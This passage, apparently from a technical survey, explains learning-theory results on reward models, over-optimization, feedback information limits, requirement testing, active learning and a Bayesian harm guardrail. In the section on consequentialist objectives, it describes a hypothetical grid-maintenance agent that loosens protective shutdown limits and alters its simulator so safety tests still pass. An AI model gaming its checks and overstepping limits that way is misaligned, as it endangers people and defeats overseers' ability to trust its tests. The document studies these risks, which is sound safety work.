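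The pessimistic method forms the set of all reward functions compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level. It scores each policy by the lowest reward that any function in the set gives it, then picks the policy with the highest score. The data determine the value of a summary to within about 1/√n, so "summary only" receives a small penalty. A single comparison provides all the evidence about the value of flattery, so the penalty for flattery stays large however many comparisons the developer adds that don't involve it.

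The general proof is short. If the true reward function is in the set, no policy's pessimistic score exceeds its true reward. The chosen policy's true reward is therefore at least its own pessimistic score, which is at least the pessimistic score of the best policy. So the loss is at most the amount by which the method undervalues the best policy. Zhu and colleagues bound this by a constant times

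√((d + ln(1/δ)) / n) · (coverage of the best policy)

where d is the number of features and the second factor is high when the data say little about the responses of the best policy. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The data need not cover the bad policies at all, because ignorance about them only lowers their scores. Plain maximization has no such protection, since any poorly covered response may turn out to have an inflated estimate.

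The method needs a set of compatible reward functions, which nobody can compute exactly for a large neural network, so developers approximate it with several reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble and uses the lowest reward that any member gives a response. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n and proves that, with a suitable penalty, the pessimistic version beats plain best-of-n in a model with normally distributed rewards. But an ensemble can only reveal errors on which its members disagree. Reward models built on the same language model share biases from pretraining, and if they all overrate confident answers, the lowest score will also be too high.

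Pessimism also has a drawback when the data cover the best policy poorly. An excellent answer gets a low score if nobody has compared answers of its kind, so the policy learns not to produce it. The guarantee still holds but is weak, and only new comparisons can improve it.

Pessimism does not protect against biased judges either. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses pessimistic learning from ratings and from comparisons. Comparisons have an advantage when ratings are strongly biased, but it cannot be proved if bias and uncertainty are equally strong in both. If annotators on average rate a worse response above the best one, no amount of such ratings will identify the best, and the reward functions compatible with the data will all share the annotators' mistake.

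### Errors that do no harm

So far, an error in the reward model has been something to avoid. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that its effect depends on what the policy does during training. They study policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. The policy gives each response y a number, its *logit*, and chooses y with a probability proportional to e raised to that number. If the responses have no features in common, training changes the logit at the rate

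π(y) · (r̂(y) − V)

where V is the policy's current average score. A response gains only if its score is above average, and gains slowly if the policy rarely gives it.

Scoring a terrible response too high is generally harmless if the score is still below the starting average, because the response then gains no probability. An error on a response that the policy almost never gives also has almost no effect, but the same error can matter in a longer run, because the probability permitted by the theorem shrinks exponentially with training time. Best-of-n with a large n would also find the response.

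Other errors in the reward model help the policy learn the best response sooner. Suppose a policy gives the best response, worth 1, with probability 0.001, a mediocre one worth 0.8 with probability 0.3, and otherwise responses worth −1. Its average reward is −0.46. With a perfect reward model, the logit of the mediocre response at first grows about 260 times as fast as that of the best one, because the policy gives it far more often. The policy settles on the mediocre response and leaves it only very slowly. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start.

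The proof covers a single prompt, exact gradients and responses with unrelated features, but the effect also appeared when the researchers trained a language model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could make it learn only the easier one, while rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally hard, either scheme tended to work. In some cases with unequal difficulty, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so knowing how often the model follows each instruction before training is not enough to choose the right scheme.

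Shang and colleagues also used the distinction to improve the usual measure of a reward model, its accuracy, which is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, again with another reward model in place of human judges, and checked which measure better predicted how much the language models improved. The new measure usually did better than accuracy, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Learning theory's bounds on prediction error concern accuracy, so a developer can learn little from even a tight bound about which of two reward models will train the better assistant.

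## How much information about preferences is enough

If a developer cannot predict from a reward model's accuracy how good an assistant it will train, a more basic question is how much information about people's preferences training needs to produce an acceptable result. Researchers have recently measured this in several ways, including in bits, messages, requirements and the size of the class of reward functions. Developers can already use one of these answers, the number of requirements on which to test a finished model. Most of the others show what is possible or impossible under assumptions that nobody can yet check for a real system.

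### The length of the designer's message

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a designer who must give a very capable agent an objective. The designer's true reward function r\* scores every possible outcome between −1 and 1. The agent does not know r\*. It receives a proxy r̂, learns exactly how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected score under r̂. Such an objective is *consequentialist* because the score depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about.

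The *mutual information* I(r\*; r̂) is the average number of bits by which knowing r̂ reduces uncertainty about r\*. If the agent builds r̂ from a message of k bits, then k is at least I(r\*; r̂), because the message cannot remove more than k bits of uncertainty and processing it adds no information about r\*. If the message's length may vary with r\*, its average length can be slightly less than the mutual information, but only by about 23 bits when the mutual information is four million bits.

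A comparison between two answers conveys at most one bit, because the label has only two possible values. If each answer is equally likely to be the better one and the Bradley–Terry margin is 1, people choose the better answer 73% of the time, and a label conveys 0.16 bits. If the choice of pairs reveals nothing about r\*, 100,000 comparisons at that margin supply at most 16,000 bits, the size of 2,000 characters of plain text.

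Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. An *uninformed policy* reflects no knowledge of the environment or of r\*. For example, a robot controlled by a neural network with random weights will probably fall over and lie still. Let V₀ be the best expected true reward that any such policy achieves. An *uninformed reward function* also reflects no knowledge of the environment or of r\*, but the agent optimizes it with full knowledge of its environment. Let V₁ be the best expected true reward that results from optimizing such a function, and σ₁ the standard deviation of that reward. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V₁ is far below V₀. For instance, a superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the images that scored highest.

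They then choose a safety threshold T between V₁ + σ₁/2 and V₀, and call an expected true reward below T catastrophic. A catastrophe is thus a result sufficiently worse than that of an agent that does nothing useful. An agent that maximized −r\* could do even worse.

Let p be the probability that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments and taken for the most attainable outcome. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that r\* reveals nothing about which outcomes the agent can bring about. If the agent's expected true reward is at least T, then

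I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(T ‖ V₁ + σ₁/2)

Here KL(a ‖ b) is the divergence, in bits, between a coin that lands heads with probability a and one that lands heads with probability b.

### Four million bits

The paper's simplest case shows where the two factors come from. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with reward 1, or unsafe, with reward 0. Only one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the agent can attain any given outcome with a probability of one in a million. Nine in ten policies still lead to safe outcomes, because most policies change very little. Then V₁ is 0.001 and V₀ is 0.9. Let T be 0.5.

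Imagine that someone has sorted all outcomes at random into a million groups, and that the environment puts exactly one group within the agent's reach. The designer writes the message without knowing which group that is. The agent will choose the outcome in that group that r̂ scores highest, so the highest-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of all the groups. Without any information, it is safe with probability 0.001. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least KL(0.5 ‖ 0.001), or 3.98 bits. The rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group is useless for the others, and the total is at least 3.98 million bits. (No reward is negative here, so the bound holds with V₁ in place of V₁ + σ₁/2.)

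| Probability that a given outcome is attainable | Bits needed | Comparisons needed at a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4 million | 25 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion | 25 billion |

A typical preference dataset of a hundred thousand pairs could meet the requirement in the first row but not in the others.

Marklund and colleagues apply the theorem to an agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. If its score depends on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests, the agent may loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. An outcome here is the entire future record of requests, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need a contingency plan covering millions or billions of them.

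These figures are illustrations, and the first is probably too high. The number of bits in the theorem is roughly T · log₂(1/s), where s is the fraction of outcomes that are safe, rather than the number needed to describe an outcome in full. If nobody cares about most of the details in a log, identifying some safe log takes far fewer bits than writing one out.

### When the theorem applies

The assumption of independent rewards means that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another that is almost identical. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and rewards are independent across cells. The theorem still holds, with p now the probability that the agent can reach a given cell. They argue that p would hardly rise, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together.

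The argument depends on what the cells contain. Suppose each cell holds 1,000 outcomes from the example above. If all the outcomes in a cell are attainable or unattainable together, the bound stays at four million bits. If each outcome is attainable independently, the agent has almost a one in 1,000 chance of being able to reach a given cell, and the bound falls to about 4,000 bits. If people mainly want the lights to stay on at a reasonable price, the cells may be so broad that a capable agent can reach almost any of them, and the bound is only a few bits.

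A good prior also weakens the result. An agent that has learned from human text that blackouts are bad does not treat the rewards of all outcomes as draws from one distribution. An "uninformed" reward function may use everything in the prior, so V₁ may rise above V₀, leaving no room between them for the threshold T. One could instead count the text as part of the designer's message. A reward model with eight billion weights of 16 bits each can hold up to 128 billion bits about r\*, whatever their source. That is more than any row of the table requires, but far less than a million terabytes.

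Text also violates the condition that r̂ may depend on the environment only through r\*, because people write about the world they live in. This condition accounts for most of the four million bits. A designer who knew which group of outcomes was reachable would only need to identify a safe outcome in that group, and the bound would be about four bits. Designers can learn this by watching and correcting the agent, or by answering its questions. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy in these ways, but leave to future work the conditions under which such updates would prevent a catastrophe.

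The paper makes it plausible that arbitrary optimization ends badly, but assumes this without proof. The assumption is reasonable for an agent with power over its surroundings, but not for a system whose only outcome is a piece of text. In that case, a random policy and an agent that maximizes a random reward function both produce gibberish, so V₁ and V₀ are about equal.

The bound also disappears if the designer can reward actions. A reward of 1 for lying still and 0 for anything else contains no information about r\*, yet it can secure the full V₀. A consequentialist proxy cannot express this instruction, because it does not depend on what the agent did. But to reward actions, the designer must know which ones are good, whereas a consequentialist objective could reward an agent for curing cancer without the designer knowing how to do it. Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover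 any objective that the AI industry now produces. This seems too strong, because although a reward for passing tests is based on an outcome, a reward model that scores the wording of an answer is mostly scoring an action.

### Weak optimization of a weak proxy

Even a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent does not optimize it too hard. Suppose several uninformed policies tie for best. The agent starts from a random choice among them and optimizes r̂ with the usual KL penalty, with β written as 1/λ. A higher λ therefore means stronger optimization. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any number of bits K above zero, some proxy containing at most K bits about r\* and some value of λ together give an expected true reward above V₀. This holds whenever the sets of policies and outcomes are finite and some of the tied policies may turn out better than others.

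The proof uses the proxy r̂ = ηr\* + noise, with η small. As λ rises from zero, the expected true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the tied policies. If η is 0.1 and the standard deviation of those values is 0.1, the reward rises by 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem guarantees this initial rise but does not establish how far it continues, so a developer would still have to find a safe λ by experiment.

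### Messages until agreement

A designer and an agent could also exchange messages in both directions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a process in which rational agents communicate until they probably and approximately agree on a set of tasks. They can always reach agreement, but doing so may take impractically long. For agents with limited computing power, the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the number of tasks, the number of agents and the size of the task space. Unlimited computing power does not help if the task space grows exponentially with the length of the input. A task that depends on 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs. A lower bound shows that no procedure can, in general, avoid exponential communication when there are exponentially many distinct tasks or agents.

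These are worst cases, and people's wishes for different tasks usually have much in common. But the result is a reason not to negotiate every task separately. A developer would rather negotiate some of them and hope the system does well on the rest.

### Meeting requirements not used in training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, turn this hope into a learning problem. They replace the single objective with a probability distribution over requirements, which they call proxies. Each requirement consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ. A model h violates the requirement if its expected loss on D exceeds τ. *Aligned-PAC learning* means finding a model that minimizes

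P(E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ)

where the probability is over requirements and the expectation is over examples x from the requirement's own D.

The thresholds prevent success on one requirement from compensating for failure on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a car that learns to drive by imitating people. Predicting slightly better where people drive on a wide, empty road can outweigh failing to swerve at a rare hazard in the car's average loss. Treating hazards and ordinary driving as separate requirements prevents this trade-off.

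The learner sees n requirements, and m examples in total. Its *proxy complexity* is the number of requirements it must see to do well on the rest. Testing a finished model is much easier than learning one. The developer draws new requirements, tests the model on k fresh examples for each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. If the model violates more than a fraction ε of all requirements by more than γ, it passes with probability at most δ, provided that

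number of requirements ≥ 2 ln(1/δ) / ε

examples per requirement ≥ ln 2 / (2γ²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, a model that violates a requirement by more than γ still passes it with probability at most e^(−2kγ²), which is at most one half for this number of examples. Each new requirement therefore exposes an unacceptable model with probability at least ε/2, and the probability that none of n requirements exposes it is at most e^(−nε/2).

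| Fraction violated, ε | Margin, γ | Requirements (95% confidence) | Examples for each | Total examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 120 | 35 | 4,200 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 600 | 35 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 600 | 3,466 | 2.1 million |

A developer could run the first two tests today, on a model of any size. But to pass reliably, the model needs to be considerably better than the thresholds require. Suppose every threshold is an error rate of 10%, and the model's true error rate is 1% on every requirement. With 35 examples per requirement, four errors are enough to fail one, and the model has about a 22% chance of failing at least one of the 600 requirements.

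It takes more data to measure how much worse a model does on new requirements than on the ones it trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define this gap using the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold. To estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simpler method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples. A second method needs total examples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, where ε is now the error allowed in the estimate. They prove that no method can reduce the number of examples or requirements by more than a constant factor beyond this.

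How many requirements a model must train on is still an open question, but the union bound gives an answer for a finite hypothesis class. If 80 bits can describe everything that training changes, as in the restricted adaptation that Lamb and colleagues tested, about 2,900 requirements are enough to keep the gap below 0.1. For standard LoRA, which takes 800,000 bits, the bound gives 28 million. Both figures assume that the developer can measure the expected loss on each requirement exactly.

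Meeting all the training requirements at once is also difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose training a series of models, each time giving more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed, then choosing one of the models at random whenever the system runs. They prove that this works if some model meets every requirement by a margin and each training run comes close enough to the best achievable result. With 100 requirements and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem requires 24,355 training runs, more than most developers could carry out. The theorem limits only the average loss over the models, so an individual model may still violate a requirement.

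The test in the table has a weakness too, because somebody must supply the distribution of requirements. A developer's list is not a random sample of what people want. A requirement that nobody thought of has probability zero, so violating it does not count against the model. Holding back part of the list shows whether the model meets requirements like those on the list. If the 600 requirements are variations on ten ideas, they provide little more evidence than ten requirements would. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest having an AI system propose requirements, and acknowledge that this system may share blind spots with the model under test.

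### Choosing well without predicting every judgement

A developer may need less information if the assistant only has to find one good response. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) assumes that every response is either good or bad, and that the true reward function belongs to a known class R. An existing policy gives a good response with probability at least γ. For each of m requests, the developer draws k responses from this policy and learns which are good. The assistant then sees k responses to a new request and must pick a good one with probability at least 1 − ε.

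An app can sometimes choose an acceptable option even when predicting people's judgements is hopeless. Suppose every route has a direct train, which Mara always accepts, and a slow one, which she accepts on some routes and refuses on others without any pattern. No finite number of records would reveal her opinion of every slow train, and the class of her possible preferences has infinite VC dimension. But if every list the app receives includes at least one train she would accept, it can choose correctly without any records. It books the direct train whenever one is listed. Otherwise the slow train is the only option, so it must be acceptable.

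Hanneke and his co-authors define the *alignment dimension* of R using pairs in which both responses answer the same request. It is the largest number d of such pairs for which, however we label one response in each pair good and the other bad, some reward function in R agrees with all the labels. In Mara's case the dimension is zero, because no function in the class rates a direct train as bad. They prove that a finite sample is enough if and only if the alignment dimension is finite.

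Their method is a tournament. The learner studies pairs of one good and one bad response to learn which is which. For a new request, it compares every pair of candidates and picks the response with the most wins. Suppose B of the candidates are bad. If the learner gets every mixed pair right, each good response beats all B bad ones, while a bad response can win at most B − 1 comparisons.

More familiar methods can fail on the same problem. A reward function fitted to Mara's records may wrongly rate slow trains as acceptable on new routes, and an app using it may book one. A pessimistic app avoids that mistake but can fail if there is a single exception. Suppose that on one unknown route Mara always accepts the slow train and may refuse the direct one. Then for any new route, some reward function compatible with the records rates the direct train as unacceptable, and another rates the slow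 train as unacceptable. A pessimistic app therefore rejects both. Yet the alignment dimension is only 1, and an app that always books the direct train will be wrong on at most one route.

A developer cannot use the theorem to work out how many requests are needed. If γ is 0.1 and ε is 0.05, the learner should see 37 candidates, which form 666 pairs. For an alignment dimension of 10 and 95% confidence, about 22 million requests, times an unspecified constant, are enough, with 37 judged responses to each. For the same dimension and number of candidates, the paper's lower bound does not rule out that a single request is enough. Hanneke and colleagues leave the best possible dependence on γ, ε and δ as an open problem.

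Every practical reward model has a finite alignment dimension, so finiteness does not distinguish one from another. A class needs at least 2^d reward functions to allow every combination of winners across d pairs, so a network with a billion 16-bit weights has an alignment dimension of at most 16 billion. The dimension can be infinite only for an infinite class. The theorem also requires correct good-or-bad labels, which fits automatic checks of mathematics or code better than human preferences. Hanneke and his co-authors have not yet extended it to real-valued rewards and comparisons.

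### What a judge can convey

The human judge may be a tighter limit than the number of labels. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats feedback as a channel with two stages. What a person truly wants in a given case, U, leads to an internal judgement H, which is simpler than U because attention and memory are limited. The person then expresses H as feedback Y. Neither stage can restore lost information, so

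I(U; Y) ≤ min{I(U; H), I(H; Y)}

Let C be an upper limit on this information, in bits. Suppose U is one of M equally likely targets, and acting on the wrong one counts as an error. An inequality due to Robert Fano then gives

error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible targets and feedback of one bit, the system must err at least 80% of the time. An error rate of 5% would require feedback of at least 8.5 bits. The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot bring the error below this minimum.

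That conclusion assumes that each decision has a new target and that the system receives one piece of feedback about it. If the 1,024 targets are instead the possibilities for one person's stable tastes, ten well-chosen questions with reliable answers identify the right one. With comparisons at a margin of 1, Fano's inequality implies that at least 54 are needed for an error rate of 5%. More labels do lower the floor in this case, because each adds information about the same target.

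More labels do not remove the floor when every label depends on the same limited judgement. If each of n labels reflects U only through a shared H, then I(U; Y₁, …, Yₙ) ≤ I(U; H) for any n. If a thousand annotators all overlook the gap in a proof, the developer learns nothing about it from their labels. This limit already constrains practice, although nobody has measured C for a pool of annotators. Cao lists that measurement as future work.

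A developer can roughly estimate how much information each judgement conveys by using cases with known answers, such as the pairs of correct and deliberately broken programs in *RightDiff*. If judges pick the correct program 60% of the time, each judgement conveys 0.03 bits. If more time or better tools raise this to 99%, each conveys 0.92 bits, about thirty times as much. Paying for better judgements could then be worth as much as buying thirty times as many labels, and more if the judges fail on the same programs.

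## Learning one case at a time and choosing what to ask

Most of the guarantees so far assume that future cases will come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. *Online learning* doesn't need this assumption. Cases arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts the answer to each before seeing the true answer. The cases may come in any order, even one that an adversary has chosen to cause as many mistakes as possible.

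### Counting mistakes

Suppose that one hypothesis in a finite class H is always right. The *halving algorithm* keeps every hypothesis that has made no mistakes so far, and predicts whatever most of them predict. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and it discards them. After k mistakes, at most |H|/2^k hypotheses remain. The right one always survives, so k can't exceed log₂|H|. However many journeys Mara makes, the limit is one mistake for her three rules and 1,000 mistakes for 2^1000 hypotheses.

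Because people are inconsistent, halving would sooner or later discard every hypothesis. *Exponential weights* is a more forgiving method. It gives each hypothesis the weight e^(−η · mistakes so far), where η is a small positive number, and follows a hypothesis drawn at random in proportion to the weights. Let pₜ be the probability that it errs in round t. The total weight starts at |H|, and by the inequality used to prove Hoeffding's bound, round t multiplies it by at most e^(−ηpₜ + η²/8). If the best hypothesis makes m mistakes in T rounds, the total weight at the end is at least e^(−ηm). Taking logarithms gives

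(expected mistakes) − m ≤ ln|H|/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest at η = √(8 ln|H|/T), where it equals √(T ln|H|/2). This is a *regret bound*, a limit on how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in H.

With 2^1000 hypotheses and a million rounds, the bound is about 18,600 excess mistakes, or 1.9% of the rounds. The union bound gave the same 1.9% for a million independent records, so dropping the independence assumption doesn't make the bound larger here. However, the bound only compares the learner with the best single hypothesis. If Mara takes the cheapest train for half a million journeys and the fastest one after that, no single hypothesis predicts her well, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the learner will either.

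A developer doesn't have to know in advance whether some hypothesis is perfect. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives an algorithm that runs halving until no hypothesis is left, then switches to weighting the hypotheses. With the same numbers, it makes at most 1,000 mistakes if some hypothesis is perfect. If none is, it makes at most about 19,600 more mistakes than the best hypothesis.

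### When the mistakes happen

Jessica Taylor, in *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning*, points out that such a bound limits how many mistakes the learner makes but not when it makes them, so one may fall on a pivotal decision. An app could book ten thousand journeys correctly and then spend Mara's savings on a pass she can't return, the first time it has the chance. Taylor does not consider this a fault of the algorithm, because there is no reason to expect a learner to get a pivotal decision right if it has seen nothing like it.

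Giving the pivotal decision a larger loss does not help. The bound requires losses between 0 and 1, so if one decision matters as much as a million ordinary ones, an ordinary mistake must have a loss of one millionth. A learner that got a million ordinary decisions wrong, and the pivotal one too, would then have a total loss of 2, well within the 18,600 that the bound allows.

### Questions that halve the candidates

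As a remedy, Taylor proposes *active learning*, in which the learner looks for cases where its hypotheses disagree and asks about those before it has to act. Suppose Mara accepts the slower train if it saves at least k pounds, where k is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. The app first asks whether she would take the slower train to save £512. Either answer rules out half of the thresholds, and the app can find k in ten questions by halving the remaining thresholds each time. If it waited for savings to come up at random, it would typically need about 1,500 records to find k exactly. With about a million possible thresholds (2^20), 20 well-chosen questions are enough.

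The app books nothing until it has finished asking, so it makes no mistakes while it learns. It can also detect when it has finished. In a comment under her essay, Taylor adds that if H contains the right hypothesis and the learner does not wrongly eliminate it, the learner either finds that hypothesis or reports that it is still uncertain.

The method depends on finding questions that split the candidates roughly in half, and sometimes no such question exists. Taylor's counterexample is a base rule h together with many hypotheses that each differ from h on only one case, a different case for each. If h is right, each question eliminates at most one wrong hypothesis, the one that differs from h on the case asked about. With 2^20 cases, the method then needs about a million questions instead of 20.

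The VC dimension does not reflect this difficulty, since it is 1 for both these hypotheses and the threshold rules. The class is easy to learn by the other standards. If all cases are equally likely, a learner that always follows h has an expected error of at most one in a million, and online it makes at most one mistake. The questions are necessary only if that one mistake could matter a great deal.

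Taylor notes that the problem could arise with a class of programs like Solomonoff's, and she wonders whether a preference for short descriptions would solve it. A rough calculation suggests it would help only partly. Suppose the instruction to make an exception takes 10 bits. Naming one case out of 2^20 takes another 20, so each rule with one exception is 2^30 times less probable than the base rule. But there are 2^20 such rules, so together they are about a thousandth as probable as the base rule, and asking a few dozen questions hardly changes that. The 10-bit figure depends, as before, on the programming language.

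If a question could cover many cases at once, each answer could again rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. If Mara could say whether her exception, if she has one, lies in the first half of the list, about 20 answers would locate it. But people can't reliably answer questions about half a million situations they have never considered. A commenter suspected that the choice of H largely determined the result, and Taylor largely agreed, saying that a class tends to be either hard to split or not very general.

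### What a budget of comparisons can buy

Noisy answers weaken active learning even when good questions exist. If Mara had a one-in-ten chance of answering any question wrongly, the app would need about twice as many questions as it would without errors. Under the Bradley–Terry model, though, her answers are least reliable on the questions that would locate her threshold, because the two options are almost equally good. When the margin between them is 0.1, for example, the app needs about 1,100 labels to tell which one she prefers.

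Roy, Ren and Yu (2026), in *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing*, prove what this implies for a fixed budget. A developer has several language models and wants to send each request to the one that people would like best. In each of T rounds, the developer sees a request, picks two models in the light of all earlier results, and learns which answer a judge preferred. The regret is the average reward lost by the final choice of models. For any way of picking the pairs, there are preferences for which the expected regret is at least a constant times

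√(d/T)

where d is the Natarajan dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to choices among more than two options.

The proof uses d kinds of request. For each kind, all the models are equally good except one, which is better by √(d/T), and the developer doesn't know which of two candidates it is. Each kind gets about T/d comparisons. Detecting a margin of Δ takes a number of comparisons proportional to 1/Δ², which is also T/d for this margin, so the developer still picks the wrong model for a sizeable share of the kinds. Each wrong pick is worse than the best model by √(d/T), so halving the worst-case regret takes four times as many comparisons, however the developer chooses them.

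Roy and colleagues also give a method that matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. It picks each pair with a probability proportional to m(1 − m), where m is the current estimate of how often one model beats the other. An evenly matched pair comes up 2.8 times as often as one where the better model wins 90% of the time. The guarantee is asymptotic, because it contains an unspecified term that vanishes as T grows. Its known constants are also so large that, for five models with win rates between 10% and 90%, the bound is vacuous below several hundred trillion comparisons.

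The experiments are more encouraging. On MT-Bench, which has 80 questions in eight categories answered by six older language models, a policy learned from 100 comparisons chosen this way agreed with nearly 80% of the recorded preferences, while one learned from 100 random comparisons did little better than guessing. The method also did much better than random choice on an early collection from Arena. On a recent Arena collection, restricted to the five models with the most data, neither approach did much better than guessing after 300 comparisons. The researchers suggest that the best models are now too similar for broad categories of request to separate them. When every pair is close to even, the method picks pairs almost uniformly, so it has no advantage over random choice.

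A developer who cannot generate new cases may also have to choose what to label from an existing pool. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, study this problem for numerical rewards instead of comparisons. They start from a fixed record of an agent's behaviour, obtain B reward labels, fit a reward model to them, and use it to fill in the missing rewards before training a policy. Their bound on the policy's loss is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the recorded behaviour, and no choice of labels changes it. The second depends on how uncertain the reward model is about the situations the best policy would visit, and it shrinks roughly as 1/√B when the labels are well chosen.

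This result requires the pool to cover every feature that matters to the best policy. If the pool leaves one out, no labelling strategy can make up for the omission. An app whose pool contains only day trains can't learn how much Mara would value a bed on a night train, whatever it asks.

Asking about the situations where the reward model is most uncertain is not enough either, because those may be situations that no good policy would reach. Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying a measure of uncertainty by a measure of how readily a case leads to situations that currently look valuable. The table gives the share of situations that had to be labelled before the policy reached 95% of the performance possible with all of them labelled.

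| Task | Combined score | Uncertainty only | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.88% |
| Simulated running robot | 0.71% | 2.49% | 7.06% |

In a small artificial environment where the reward was a weighted sum of eight known features, the method needed 12 labels and random choice needed 132. Twelve is close to the minimum, since eight exact labels are generally necessary to determine eight weights. In all these tests the true rewards came from a simulator, so the results don't show how the method performs with people, who get tired and change their minds.

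### Saying "I don't know"

Often a learner can't choose its cases but can decline to answer. Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh formalized this in 2008 as the *KWIK* ("knows what it knows") framework. For each case, the learner must either give an accurate prediction or say "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, so it is judged by how rarely it says "I don't know".

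For a finite class with one perfect hypothesis, the learner predicts only when all the remaining hypotheses agree. Each "I don't know" then eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the learner can say it at most |H| − 1 times. Halving has a much lower limit of log₂|H|, but that limit is on mistakes, not on "I don't know" answers. This table compares the worst cases for two classes of about a million hypotheses.

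| | Threshold rules | Base rule with at most one exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by halving | 20 | 1 |
| Questions the learner chooses | 20 | about a million |
| "I don't know" in KWIK | about a million | about a million |

The threshold rules are hard in KWIK because an adversary can present the savings in order, from £1 upwards, so that each refusal rules out only one threshold. For the base rule, allowing the learner one mistake would make all million questions unnecessary. Whether to allow it depends on how bad that mistake could be.

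Some classes require far fewer questions. If Mara's reward is a weighted sum of price, time and changes, and she can state it exactly as a number, the app needs at most three questions, even though the class is infinite. Once it knows her rewards for three journeys whose features are linearly independent, it can calculate her reward for any other. Noise increases the number of questions again. To estimate how often she takes the direct train, with 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.05, the app has to say "I don't know" about 740 times by Hoeffding's inequality, and it must do so separately for each kind of journey it treats as unrelated.

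KWIK assumes that someone supplies the answer whenever the learner abstains, but an assistant that refuses a request usually never finds out whether its answer would have been fine. Learning theorists call this *apple tasting*, because you learn whether an apple is good only if you bite it. The learner has to accept some doubtful cases, since otherwise it would go on rejecting good ones forever. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that if there are n hypotheses and n is at least T, a deterministic learner may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to √(T log n) in T rounds, even when one of the hypotheses is always right. For 2^1000 hypotheses and a million rounds, this is about 26,000 mistakes, leaving out the constant, compared with 1,000 for halving with full feedback.

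Knowing when to abstain also depends on the class H. If the truth lies outside H, all the remaining hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will then give that answer instead of abstaining.

### The most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to harmful actions. Before an AI system acts, a *guardrail* estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The guardrail uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of a list of theories about the world, assuming that one of them is true. Suppose the risk of some action is 0.1% under theories with a combined probability of 99%, and 90% under one theory with the remaining 1%. The average risk is about 1%, so a guardrail that compared the average with a 5% threshold would allow the action. If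 the improbable theory is true, the action will probably cause harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most cautious theory that is still plausible, much as pessimistic training scores a policy by its lowest plausible reward.

For independent data from a fixed distribution, they pick the theory τ with the highest value of

P(τ | data) · P(harm | action, τ)

With enough data, the true theory becomes the most probable one. From then on, any theory with a higher product must predict at least as much harm, so the guardrail's estimate is never below the true risk. But the theorem guarantees this only from some number of observations N onwards, and doesn't give N. In the example, the rule picks the cautious theory because 0.01 · 0.9 exceeds 0.99 · 0.001. If the cautious theory's probability were 0.1% instead of 1%, the rule would pick the other one and underestimate the risk by a factor of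 900.

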